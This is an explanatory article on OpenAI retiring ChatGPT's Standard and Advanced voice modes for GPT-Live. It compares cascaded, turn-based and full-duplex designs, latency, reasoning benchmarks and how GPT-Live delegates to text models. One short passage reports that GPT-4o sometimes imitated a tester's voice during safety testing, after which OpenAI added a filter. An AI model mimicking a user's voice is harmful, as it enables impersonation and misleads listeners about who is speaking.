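# OpenAI's retirement of ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard voice modes in favour of GPT-Live

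## What OpenAI announced and why

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw two of ChatGPT's three voice modes, Advanced and Standard. Both will disappear from ChatGPT's settings on 11 December 2026. Anyone who still has one of them selected that day will move automatically to the third mode, Live, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Retire ChatGPT Advanced And Standard Voice Modes From December 11*.

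Both older modes remain available until the cut-off. The change applies to every ChatGPT subscription, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*, a report mostly about users angered by the decision. However, McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that some business customers will switch later, and that Advanced will continue to run live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live cannot yet do. The plan had not changed by 30 November, when a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了* (2026), gave the same date and also said the switch would be automatic.

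The three modes work quite differently, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the company's launch post for the newest one, covers all of them.

Standard is the original voice mode, from 2023. It uses one model to turn the user's speech into text, a second to write an answer and a third to read the answer aloud. Engineers call this a cascaded system because the models work one after another.

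Advanced followed in 2024 and uses a single model to process the user's audio and generate audio replies. It is turn-based, so it replies only when the user appears to have finished speaking.

Live runs on GPT-Live, a family of full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes the work to another OpenAI model and keeps the conversation going in the meantime.

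### Mode, model and preset voice

A mode is the option (Live, Advanced or Standard) that a user picks under Settings > Voice. The model is the software that runs the conversation in that mode. The preset voice is the named voice ChatGPT speaks in, such as Cove or Juniper.

The model a user talks with in Live depends on their plan, even when two users choose the same preset voice, such as Cove. According to the plan limits in *ChatGPT Voice*, OpenAI's help article for the feature, Plus subscribers get GPT-Live-1.1 and free users get GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, a smaller version. On either plan, Live may also use another model in the background for harder questions. In July that model was GPT-5.5. On 9 September OpenAI (2026) added GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, with the choice depending on the user's plan.

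OpenAI also changes the models behind a mode without renaming the mode. Live started in July on GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, and OpenAI began replacing them with GPT-Live-1.1 and Quip on 15 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Standard's text model has changed too. When OpenAI demonstrated Standard in July 2026 for comparison with GPT-Live, the answers came from GPT-5.5 Instant, which did not exist when Standard first appeared. Someone who has used Standard since 2023 has therefore heard answers from several text models, and may like Standard for its pacing, its voice, or the way the current text model writes.

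ChatGPT has nine long-standing preset voices: Arbor, Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper, Maple, Sol, Spruce and Vale. OpenAI "remastered" all nine for GPT-Live in July, and in October it added voices that are available only in Live, including pairs for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish. Someone who listens to Cove in Standard today can still choose Cove after 11 December, but a different model will produce the voice, so it may not sound the same.

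OpenAI's naming is confusing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* reported in 2025 that "ChatGPT Voice" was the new name for Advanced. The 2026 help article uses that name for the whole feature, with Advanced as one option inside it. Sol is a preset voice and, since September, also part of the name of a text model, GPT-6 Sol.

### From Standard to Live

OpenAI added voice conversations to ChatGPT in September 2023. According to Sunny K S in *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?*, the first release went to Plus and Enterprise subscribers on iPhones and Android phones, and OpenAI suggested using it to ask for a bedtime story or settle a dinner-table debate. This mode, now called Standard, was slow because each answer had to pass through three models. The model that wrote the reply worked from a transcript, so it missed much of how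 the user had said the words.

OpenAI built Advanced to address both problems. It was released first to a limited group of users, in the summer of 2024 according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. It ran on GPT-4o, a model that could take in audio directly and pick up cues such as how fast a person was speaking. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* reports that OpenAI planned to make Advanced the only voice mode in September 2025, then kept Standard after users complained. OpenAI therefore still has two older modes to retire.

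OpenAI next removed voice from its ChatGPT app for Mac computers, on 15 January 2026, but kept it on the website, on phones and in the Windows app. 9to5Mac's *You’ll soon lose access to ChatGPT’s Voice feature on macOS* (2025) reproduced the release note, in which OpenAI said the change would let it focus on "more unified and improved voice experiences across our apps". 9to5Mac guessed correctly that the loss was temporary. By the end of October 2026, OpenAI's help article listed voice in a ChatGPT desktop app for both macOS and Windows. This version is somewhat different from the one OpenAI removed, in that people can start tasks and direct several AI agents by talking.

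OpenAI launched GPT-Live on 8 July 2026. From 23 September, people could ask for documents and spreadsheets by voice and use plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other apps and services, during a Live conversation. OpenAI added the new models and voices on 15 October. On 10 November, four months after the launch, it announced the retirement of the older modes, giving their users 31 days' notice.

### OpenAI's reasons

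OpenAI said that retiring the older modes will let it "simplify the voice experience and focus on improving GPT-Live", as quoted by Free Press Journal. As a further reason, it reported that voice usage had nearly doubled since GPT-Live came out and that virtually everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live.

The first reason is common in software, and there is little to dispute in it. Three modes with different designs have three sets of faults to fix and three sets of behaviour to test for safety, and a team that looks after only one can do more for it. Still, the reduction in work on 11 December will be smaller than the announcement suggests. OpenAI will retire Standard and remove the option of using Advanced for ordinary conversation, but it will have to keep Advanced running because live video and screen sharing will still depend on it. It has not set a date for GPT-Live to take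 over those functions or explained how people will reach them once the Advanced option is gone, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) observed.

OpenAI also plans to use what it has learned from users of the older modes to improve the depth and detail of GPT-Live's answers, continuity between conversations, and personalisation. This reads like a partial concession that GPT-Live is not yet ahead of the older modes on all of these points. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI has also acknowledged that some people who are used to the older modes may find the move difficult.

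### How much the usage figures prove

OpenAI's case depends mostly on its usage figures, which make the removal look like a formality. But OpenAI did not define "usage" in the notice, as Sunny K S pointed out, and it published neither the total number of users nor how it measured the increase.

"Usage" could mean people, conversations, spoken turns or minutes, and one can rise without the others. If the same people talk for twice as long, minutes double without any growth in the audience. A count of turns would favour Live in particular, because a mode designed for quick back-and-forth will produce more turns in ten minutes than one that waits and then answers at length, whether or not people get more out of it.

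The only audience figure from the launch does not settle this, because it is not a count of Live users. OpenAI wrote on 8 July, the day Live began to roll out, that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation". The figure therefore describes use of the older modes. It also includes Dictation, which turns a recording into text for the user to edit and send.

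Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT as a consumer product, gave a newer weekly figure of 250 million in early November, again including dictation, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an article in the newsletter Big Technology. That is about two thirds more than the July figure. The number of people using Voice could have doubled over that period, but the two totals don't show whether it did or how many people use Voice. If 100 million people used Voice in July and 50 million used only Dictation, Voice could have grown to 200 million while the number using only Dictation stayed the same. Voice could also have grown from 50 million to 100 million while the number using only Dictation rose from 100 million to 150 million.

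Some of the growth probably has nothing to do with voice. According to the same summary, ChatGPT's total audience is 1.2 billion people a week, up by 200 million in two months. If the newcomers use voice about as often as everyone else, voice use would have risen by a fifth over those two months with no change in the product. The plugins and better accents added in September and October also give people reasons to use voice that are separate from the full-duplex design. OpenAI changed the daily time limits on 9 September too, which could raise or lower a count of minutes.

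The claim that virtually all voice users are on GPT-Live has a different weakness, which is that GPT-Live has been the default since July. OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 the standard model for its paid Go, Plus and Pro plans and GPT-Live-1 mini the standard model for free users, so tapping the Voice button opened the new system unless the user had changed the setting. Quartz (2026) also described the launch as replacing Advanced by default. Standard and Advanced remained as "legacy versions", but users had to know they still existed and select one in the settings. Most people don't change their settings, so one would expect a very high share for GPT-Live whether users loved it or were indifferent to it, which makes the share alone weak evidence of which mode they prefer.

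The proportion of people who tried Live and then switched back would be better evidence, as would a trial in which OpenAI gave some new users Standard by default and measured how many switched away. OpenAI does have direct evidence of preference from human comparisons it ran before the launch, but the results in its launch post compare GPT-Live with Advanced and not with Standard.

The default does not explain everything, though, and the two usage claims are stronger together than separately. People who dislike a default can stop using the feature, so if Live had put off a large part of the audience, total voice use would more likely have fallen than nearly doubled. Even a generous allowance for ChatGPT's overall growth does not account for the whole increase. Live therefore does not seem to have driven voice users away in large numbers, although a minority may talk to ChatGPT less than they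 used to or have gone back to an older mode.

That minority may be a small percentage of users but still a lot of people. If 100 million people use Voice, one per cent is a million. Many of them will have deliberately switched to an older mode in the settings since July, so their choice is better evidence of what they want than the choice of someone who only tapped the button. But some will be using Advanced because they want to show ChatGPT something through the camera, and OpenAI's figures do not separate them from people who prefer talking to Advanced or Standard.

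## How Standard and Advanced work

Suppose a user says, "My sister's getting married on Saturday and ... I have to give a toast. What do I say?" The user pauses for 0.8 seconds after "and", then laughs nervously before asking the question. Standard and Advanced process this request differently, and many of the complaints about each mode result from this difference.

### The question in Standard

Standard waits until the user seems to have finished, then passes the recording to a speech-recognition model, which turns it into text. The text leaves out the pause and the laugh, and reads something like "My sister's getting married on Saturday and I have to give a toast. What do I say?"

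The text model receives that line along with the earlier conversation, much as if the user had typed it. It can infer from the words that the wedding is only days away, but not that the user is nervous. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the post that introduced the model behind Advanced, lists tone, background noise and multiple speakers among the things the text model in the original voice mode could not observe.

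Recognition errors can also lead to wrong answers, because the text model has no recording to check the words against. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives an example from a test of cascaded systems. The question mentioned a "mountie", a Canadian police officer, at a subway, but the recogniser wrote "Amante". Without that clue to the country, the system answered New York City instead of Toronto.

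For the toast, the text model might write a few paragraphs of advice followed by a sample speech. A speech-synthesis model then turns this into audio in the user's preset voice. It receives only the words and punctuation, so it must infer from them where to slow down or sound warm. In 2024 OpenAI said that the original voice mode could not laugh, sing or express emotion. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model, notes that some text, such as equations and code, is awkward to convert into speech.

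### Where the time goes

In May 2024, OpenAI said the original voice mode had an average latency of 2.8 seconds when GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and 5.4 seconds when GPT-4 did. It described the models before and after the text model as simple, so most of the extra 2.6 seconds presumably came from waiting for the larger text model.

The sum below uses illustrative round figures that do not come from OpenAI. In the first column, the text model finishes a fairly long answer before speech synthesis begins. In the second, synthesis begins as soon as the first sentence is ready.

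| Step | Whole answer first | First sentence first |
|---|---|---|
| Wait to confirm that the user has finished | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Turn the speech into text | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Write the text | 3.0 s | 0.6 s |
| Produce the first sound | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Send and play it | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| **Total** | **4.8 s** | **2.4 s** |

The 0.6 seconds for a first sentence is realistic for a fast text model. In Call Centre Helper's *The Sub-Second Shortlist*, GPT-4o took a median of 0.53 seconds to complete a short reply suitable for a voice call, though with a connection already open and priority processing. Starting the speech early halves the wait in this example, but the user still waits through all five steps, and a text model that reasons at length before it writes would lengthen the third.

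Standard has remained slow. *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026), by Agora, a company that sells networking for live voice and video, found that Standard took about five seconds per turn. That is close to OpenAI's 2024 average with GPT-4, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same steps. On 9 July 2026, Agora's engineers played recorded English speech through an artificial mouth to the ChatGPT app on an iPhone. They ran 30 trials for each condition and timed the replies from sound recordings of the exchanges.

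### A full text model writes the answer

Standard's spoken replies can be as long and detailed as typed ones because a full text model writes them. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) states that cascaded systems fully preserve the text model's ability to reason, and lists delay, recognition errors and lost emotion as their drawbacks.

The chain is also easy to upgrade, because OpenAI can switch to a better text model without changing the recogniser or the synthesiser. The design allows long answers, though OpenAI could still instruct the text model to keep spoken answers short.

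### The question in Advanced

Advanced gives the user's audio directly to the model that answers. Language models work on tokens, small units of data that in text usually stand for a word or part of a word. To use such a model on speech, engineers divide the recording into short frames and encode them as audio tokens. The model uses these to generate new tokens for its reply, which a decoder turns into sound. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4o uses the same neural network for all its inputs and outputs, whether text, audio or images.

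Speech takes up far more room than text in this form. Spoken-dialogue systems of this type use 12.5 to 50 audio frames per second, according to *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* The toast question lasts about eight seconds, including the pause and the laugh, so it would fill 100 to 400 frames, while its transcript has 17 words. This is one reason voice is usually an expensive way to use an AI model, as Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) pointed out.

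Because Advanced uses one model, it does not have to wait for a transcript before working on an answer, or for finished text before speaking. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o responded to audio in 0.32 seconds on average and 0.23 seconds at best, which it compared to human response times in conversation.

Users of the ChatGPT app wait longer than that. Agora measured a median of about 1.3 seconds for Advanced, and one reply in ten took more than 2.3 seconds. Agora timed from the end of the user's speech to the first sound from the phone, so its figures include turn detection, the network and playback. If Advanced waits for half a second of silence before answering, which is OpenAI's default for developers, that wait plus the 0.32 seconds accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.3 seconds. The rest would be mostly network and playback.

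A poor connection makes the wait much longer. When Agora's engineers made the network drop 10% of the data travelling from the phone, Advanced took about 2.4 seconds longer to reply, which removed most of its advantage over Standard. Agora sells products meant to solve this problem and told readers to allow for that. It also tested only one phone in one place, so the exact figures may differ elsewhere.

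### What Advanced can hear

In Advanced, the model receives the laugh and the hesitation, so it could reassure the user in a gentler voice before suggesting a toast. In Standard, the user would have to say they were nervous.

OpenAI's safety work gives some evidence that GPT-4o detects more than a user's words. The company trained the model to hedge when a user asks it to identify an accent, with answers such as "they sound like they have a British accent". In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o also imitated the user's voice. In one recording, it shouted "No!" and continued in a voice resembling the tester's. A speech synthesiser that receives only text would have no sample of the user's voice to copy. OpenAI responded by training GPT-4o on its preset voices and adding a second system that stops the audio if the voice changes.

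But a model can receive tone of voice and make little use of it. Billa tested three speech models with publicly available weights on recognising emotion in clips from the television series *Friends*. They scored between 30% and 44%, while a cascaded system that was given only a transcript scored 52%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also took in audio directly, did no better than the cascaded system on emotion, but beat it on sarcasm by 68% to 60%. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, which describes a broader set of voice tests, also reports that some speech-to-speech systems relied mainly on the words.

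These results make it unsafe to assume that Advanced understands a speaker's mood just because the model receives the audio. They do not show how well Advanced uses tone, because Billa did not test GPT-4o.

### How silence ends a turn

Both older modes have to detect when the user has finished speaking. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an account of GPT-Live by two OpenAI engineers, explains that the earlier systems left this to a very small model called a turn detector. The much larger model that writes or speaks the answer could start only after the detector guessed that the user had finished.

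OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes the simplest method, which is to measure silence. The developer sets how loud a sound must be to count as speech and how long a silence must last to end the turn. The default silence is 0.5 seconds, according to *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection*, a page in OpenAI's Java library documentation. The page warns that a shorter setting gives faster replies but may make the model start replying during short pauses.

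In the toast question, the user pauses for 0.8 seconds after "and". With that default, the detector treats the turn as over after 0.5 seconds, and the model starts to answer "My sister's getting married on Saturday and". If the model takes 0.3 seconds to begin, it starts congratulating the user just as the user starts talking about the toast.

Raising the threshold to one second prevents this interruption, but the system then waits an extra half-second after every turn, even when the user has clearly finished. Over 20 turns, that adds ten seconds of silence. The system would also still interrupt someone who pauses for 1.2 seconds, as many people do when they are thinking, speaking a second language or trying to remember a name, so no single threshold suits both quick and slow exchanges.

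A better detector can use meaning as well as silence. OpenAI offers developers a version that uses the user's words to estimate how likely they are to have finished. It should wait longer after "Saturday and", which is incomplete, than after "What do I say?", which can be answered almost at once. A pause after "I have to give a toast" would be harder to judge, because the sentence is complete but the question is still to come. Developers can also adjust how readily this detector ends a turn.

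These settings belong to OpenAI's Realtime API, which other companies use to build voice products, and ChatGPT's settings may differ. OpenAI has said that Advanced relies on silence to detect when a user has finished speaking, and that a brief pause or background noise could make the model interrupt.

Noise also causes trouble while ChatGPT is speaking. Both modes let the user cut in, so the app has to judge whether a new sound is an interruption. Agora's engineers played background speech 30 times while ChatGPT was talking. Standard stopped every time and Advanced stopped 20 times. Advanced also stopped for two of 30 coughs. In a café, a conversation at the next table could therefore cut off a long answer. GPT-Live's full-duplex design is OpenAI's attempt to do without a separate turn detector.

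### Reasoning aloud and in text

Advanced is faster than Standard, but in early tests GPT-4o reasoned much less accurately when it worked in speech. In December 2024 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a set of 1,000 spoken questions about logic, directions and counting. In *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly when it read them and wrote its answers, while the version that listened and spoke answered 66% correctly.

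The company also linked OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, GPT-4o and an OpenAI speech synthesiser in a chain much like Standard. This chain did almost as well as GPT-4o did in text, so a user with a difficult logic question had good reason at the time to prefer the slower design.

Speaking the answer seems to have lowered GPT-4o's score more than hearing the question did. The model scored 74% when it answered written questions aloud, which accounts for 18 of the 26 lost points. This split is approximate because Artificial Analysis used different versions of GPT-4o for different parts of the test.

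*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that a text model can try an approach, detect a mistake and change course before it gives its final answer. A voice model in a live conversation has to start talking almost immediately and cannot take back what it has said, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

Their own test had 2,931 questions on mathematics, science, facts, web research and long documents. OpenAI's GPT-realtime, a voice model for developers, averaged 11.3%, while GPT-5 averaged 54.0% in text. On competition mathematics, GPT-realtime scored 6.1%, and GPT-5 scored 74.8% at a lower reasoning setting.

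Much of the gap between these scores comes from comparing a voice model with a far stronger text model. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in text, and it averaged 16.5%, with 10.4% on the mathematics. Against GPT-4o, the average gap shrinks from about 43 points to 5. GPT-realtime is not simply GPT-4o with a voice, so the 5 points are not an exact measure of how much speech lowers the score. The researchers say that their comparison of commercial systems cannot isolate the effect of speech.

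They also built a chain around GPT-5, which averaged 27.0%, more than twice GPT-realtime's score but half of GPT-5's in text. Its first response took 10.5 seconds on average. Some of the accuracy was lost because a second language model, which condensed GPT-5's reasoning for speech, introduced contradictions. OpenAI's description of Standard includes no such rewriting step, so Standard should avoid that loss.

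### Comparisons with the same text model

The effect of speech itself is clearer when researchers compare systems built on the same text model. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), the audio version of GPT-4o mini averaged 78.9% on two sets of questions when they were spoken and 85.7% when they were written. This 6.8-point drop is far smaller than the one on Big Bench Audio.

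Billa paired Whisper with the text model inside each of three speech models, then compared each chain's answers with the speech model's, one by one. Ultravox, one of the speech models, behaved almost exactly like its matching chain. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Ultravox also made the same "mountie" mistake. On such questions, which can be answered from the words alone, direct access to the sound brought little benefit.

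Noise seemed to hurt the direct approach more. When other voices were as loud as the speaker, a Whisper chain lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the tests. Billa attributes the difference to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied recordings.

Chains do not always outperform direct speech, though. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that four speech models scored lower on spoken questions than on the same questions in text, by amounts that varied greatly between tasks. For Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, a chain scored 7.5 points higher than direct speech on a set of reasoning problems but lower on a general-knowledge test. Most of the difference on the reasoning problems came from puzzles about who is telling the truth, which require the model to follow a series of linked statements.

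Training can also reduce the gap. The method in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on spoken questions to 76.8%, slightly above the 75.6% of a comparable chain. A model that processes the audio directly can avoid some of a recogniser's mistakes.

### The gap in newer voice models

By December 2026, the best voice models answered almost every question on Big Bench Audio correctly. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* was 99.8%, compared with 92% for GPT-4o in text two years earlier. The test can no longer show much difference between the leading voice models, but it does show that a model can solve this kind of problem while listening and speaking.

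OpenAI's models for developers improved as well. Its December 2024 voice model scored 65.6% and GPT-realtime, released the following year, scored 82.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils gpt-realtime, its most advanced and cheaper Speech-to-Speech model*. GPT-Realtime-2, released in May 2026, scored 96.6% when set to reason at length, but at its minimal setting it scored 71.8%, lower than GPT-realtime.

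That extra reasoning originally made users wait longer. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the time of the release, reported 1.12 seconds to the first sound at the minimal setting and 2.33 seconds at the high one. On the December leaderboard, the high setting took 1.14 seconds, almost the same as minimal. But the first sound may only be an acknowledgement, so the figure does not show how long a user waits for the answer. OpenAI explained in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* that it made low reasoning effort the default to keep delays short.

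### Whether Advanced gives shallower answers

These newer scores are a poor guide to Advanced, which does not seem to have received the same improvements. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reported in April 2026 that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and concluded that it still ran on a GPT-4o-era model. A model can be wrong about its own training, but Advanced's test results also suggest a weak model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, Advanced scored 45.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.7% on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web.

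The complaint that Advanced gives shallower answers is well supported for questions that need expert knowledge, research or several steps of reasoning. The 2024 results show that GPT-4o was less accurate when it worked in speech, and Standard has since gained newer text models. Comparing the two modes in 2026 therefore means comparing different generations of models as well as different designs.

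Other parts of the complaint are harder to test. A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar in 2025 said that Standard read out the exact response ChatGPT would normally give, whereas Advanced seemed to paraphrase and skip "the little details". This is plausible because Advanced produces speech directly instead of reading out a text model's answer. But Big Bench Audio only marks answers right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how detailed they are, and it doesn't suit requests with no correct answer, such as one for a wedding toast. A test would have to ask both modes the same everyday questions and compare the length, detail and usefulness of the replies.

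The results also do not show that a model that works directly in audio has to be shallow. In May 2026, OpenAI offered developers a much stronger audio model, while ChatGPT users who chose Advanced were apparently still talking to one from 2024. Willison (2026) wrote in July that he had mostly given up on voice mode because the old model was too weak to be a useful brainstorming partner. Axios reported that OpenAI executives acknowledged at GPT-Live's launch that month that lack of access to the company's latest text models had limited voice users.

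## How GPT-Live works

GPT-Live differs from Advanced in two main ways. Its voice model is full-duplex, and it can delegate hard questions to one of OpenAI's current text models. Neither change requires the other, since a company could build a full-duplex model that answers everything itself or attach a text model to a turn-based voice model.

### The continuous loop

GPT-Live's voice model receives audio throughout the call, even when no one is talking, and sends out its own audio at the same time. According to OpenAI, the model chooses "many times per second" whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

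GPT-Live has no fixed silence limit, so the 0.8-second pause after "Saturday and" in the wedding-toast question does not have to end the user's turn. The voice model receives the pause as a series of very short, nearly silent pieces of audio. At each one, it can consider the unfinished sentence and the hesitant voice as well as the silence. OpenAI has not said how many choices the model makes per second. If it made 12.5, as the open model Moshi does, it would choose to keep waiting ten times in a row during the pause.

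GPT-Live still has to guess whether a user has finished speaking, so *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* goes too far in arguing that full-duplex operation makes this guess redundant. A person who stops after "I have to give a toast" may be done or may be about to ask a question, and a human listener would have to guess too. The voice model now makes the guess itself, with more information, and can revise it a fraction of a second later. It receives the user's voice even while it is speaking, so it can break off if the user carries on.

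The same loop produces backchannels. GPT-Live can say "mhmm" while the user describes the wedding without ending the user's turn, which a turn-based model cannot do. It can also stay quiet for a long time, so a user could ask it to listen to a two-minute rehearsal of the toast and comment at the end. A silence-based detector might end the turn at the first dramatic pause.

How often GPT-Live makes listening sounds, or backchannels, depends partly on its instructions. *Prompting GPT-Live*, OpenAI's developer guide, gives wording for no backchannels, frequent ones and very frequent ones. Its sample instructions for an encouraging fitness coach specify roughly eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. OpenAI could presumably make GPT-Live quieter or chattier in ChatGPT in the same way, without training a new model.

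Live translation also depends on the model listening and speaking at the same time. With a turn-based model, if someone talks for 30 seconds, the listener hears no translation until they finish. GPT-Live can translate the first phrase while the speaker is on the second. The guide's instructions for an interpreter suggest what can go wrong. They tell the model to translate each phrase once, to carry on after a pause instead of starting again, and to translate questions without answering them. Without the last instruction, a traveller asking a hotel receptionist when breakfast starts might get an answer from GPT-Live.

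### Keeping the audio on time

A turn-based system can tolerate a slightly late recording, but in a continuous stream, late audio leaves a gap that the user can hear. Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI therefore gave the audio its own path, separate from searches, tool calls and saving the conversation, so that a slow search cannot hold up the speech. The engineers also rewrote the software that moves the audio, and 95% of deliveries became at least as smooth as the median delivery had been before.

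OpenAI also made calls start faster. Setting up a live audio connection normally takes six round trips between the phone and the server, and the new method takes one. If each round trip takes a tenth of a second, ChatGPT can start listening half a second sooner.

Before the launch, OpenAI sent copies of a growing share of real voice calls to GPT-Live while Advanced continued to answer the users. This exposed faults that short tests had missed. Long calls put pressure on memory, and sending a call to a distant data centre added delay at several points. The test also led the engineers to measure capacity by how many calls the whole system could keep on schedule at once, rather than how many requests a chip could handle.

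### How one model can handle two audio streams

OpenAI has published a good deal about this infrastructure but very little about the voice model, and it has not disclosed the model's size, architecture or training data in any detail. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, is much better documented and shows one way to build such a model.

Moshi works in steps of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 steps per second. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), it processes three streams at every step: the user's audio, its own audio, and a running text of what it is saying, known as its inner monologue. An audio encoder called Mimi turns each 80 milliseconds of sound into eight tokens. Each token has 2,048 possible values and so takes 11 bits, which means a second of speech takes 8 × 11 × 12.5 = 1,100 bits. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, gives the same figure.

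Two neural networks make the predictions. The first, which has 7 billion parameters, takes in all three streams up to the present and predicts the next piece of text. The second uses the first one's output to predict the eight audio tokens that Moshi will play in that step. By then another 80 milliseconds of the user's audio has arrived, and the cycle repeats.

Moshi produces audio tokens at every step, including while it listens, when they encode silence. Its text stream also needs an entry at every step. A person speaking at 150 words a minute says 2.5 words a second, so at one token per word only one step in five would carry a new word. Moshi fills the rest with padding. According to *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025), most of its text tokens are padding, and researchers can force Moshi to start a reply by inserting the token that marks the end of a stretch of padding. Moshi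 therefore starts speaking by predicting the next token, which is also how it selects words.

Separate streams also make overlap easy to represent. A transcript made of alternating turns has no natural place to record that both people were talking 3.2 seconds into the call, but Moshi has an entry for each side at that moment. *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken-dialogue models, notes that Moshi does not explicitly model speaker turns. Kyutai trained a text-only language model on audio and then on two-sided conversations, from which the model presumably learned how long people pause and when listeners murmur. Moshi's latency is 160 milliseconds in theory, the length of two steps, and about 200 in practice.

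GPT-Live may work differently. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that full-duplex operation is defined by how a system behaves rather than by a particular architecture. In some systems, a separate controller determines when to speak and the main model only writes the reply. OpenAI describes GPT-Live as a single model that processes incoming and outgoing audio together, which would put it closer to Moshi. The description does not specify how many streams GPT-Live has, how long its steps are, or whether it writes an inner monologue.

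Researchers have tried other arrangements since Moshi. The system in *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) runs channels for listening, speaking and writing together in short units of time, so it can put text on the screen while the user is still talking. In January 2026, Nvidia released PersonaPlex, a model built on Moshi. *Instruct-FD* (2026) compares six full-duplex systems, including Moshi, PersonaPlex and Google's Gemini Live, on how well they follow instructions about taking turns.

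Fast voice models are usually weaker at reasoning, and one remedy is to have them reason while the user is talking. *The Silent Thought* (2026) trained a full-duplex model to do this silently, and the model's scores rose on nearly every test. The gains were largest on questions that needed understanding and reasoning, and smaller on factual questions from the web. Unlike silent reasoning, OpenAI's remedy, delegation, can also bring in new information, such as what events are on in town this weekend.

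### How delegation works

When a request needs a search, careful reasoning or an action in another app, the voice model outputs a special marker that makes the surrounding software start a helper model. The helper is usually a text model such as GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. *Prompting GPT-Live* advises developers to list what their helper can do and state which requests should go to it. For example, the helper should handle a change to a booking, but not a greeting or a request to repeat the last answer. In ChatGPT, OpenAI makes those choices itself.

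The helper needs the conversation's context. Uberti and Malkani write that ChatGPT opens a session with the helper at the start of a call and loads the initial context into it, so the helper has processed that material before the first hard question comes up. The session stays open throughout the call, which saves time on later requests.

While the helper works, the voice model can acknowledge the request, ask about a missing detail or talk about something else. OpenAI's guide tells developers to instruct the voice model not to guess the result in the meantime. The helper returns its answer as text, and the voice model rephrases it as part of the conversation.

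This covers a delay of a few seconds much better than a long one. Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", so OpenAI also adjusted how long the helper reasons and how much it writes. To answer within a conversational pause, the helper may do less work than the same model would in a typed chat, where a user may be happy to wait a minute.

Independent research supports the idea that changing the helper can improve a voice system. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) pairs its voice model with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The voice model completed simulated customer calls about as accurately as OpenAI's GPT-realtime-mini when using the smaller version, and substantially more accurately when using the larger one. It was still less accurate than GPT-Realtime-2, which does its own reasoning,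 and slower than both OpenAI models, partly because it had to wait for the helper.

### What passes between the models

OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers on 10 September 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) includes a short piece of code that connects the voice model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a programmer asks aloud, "Where do we set the login timeout?", the exchange runs as follows.

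| From | To | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | The developer's application | A task number and the time of the request |
| The application | Codex | The conversation so far, with an instruction to answer the latest question from the code in two short spoken sentences |
| Codex | The application | The answer, as text |
| The application | GPT-Live-1 | The same text and task number, marked as something to say aloud |

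The first message does not contain the question. According to OpenAI's guide to delegation, the application has to work out what the user wants from the transcript, which GPT-Live-1 sends separately in fragments. The task number lets the application match each answer to its request when several are running. In this example, Codex can read the programmer's files but not change them, so a misheard question could lead to a wrong answer but could not damage the program.

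Developers can also let OpenAI run the helper. OpenAI's system then supplies the context and returns the result, so developers don't have to. ChatGPT, where OpenAI runs both models, probably works more like this.

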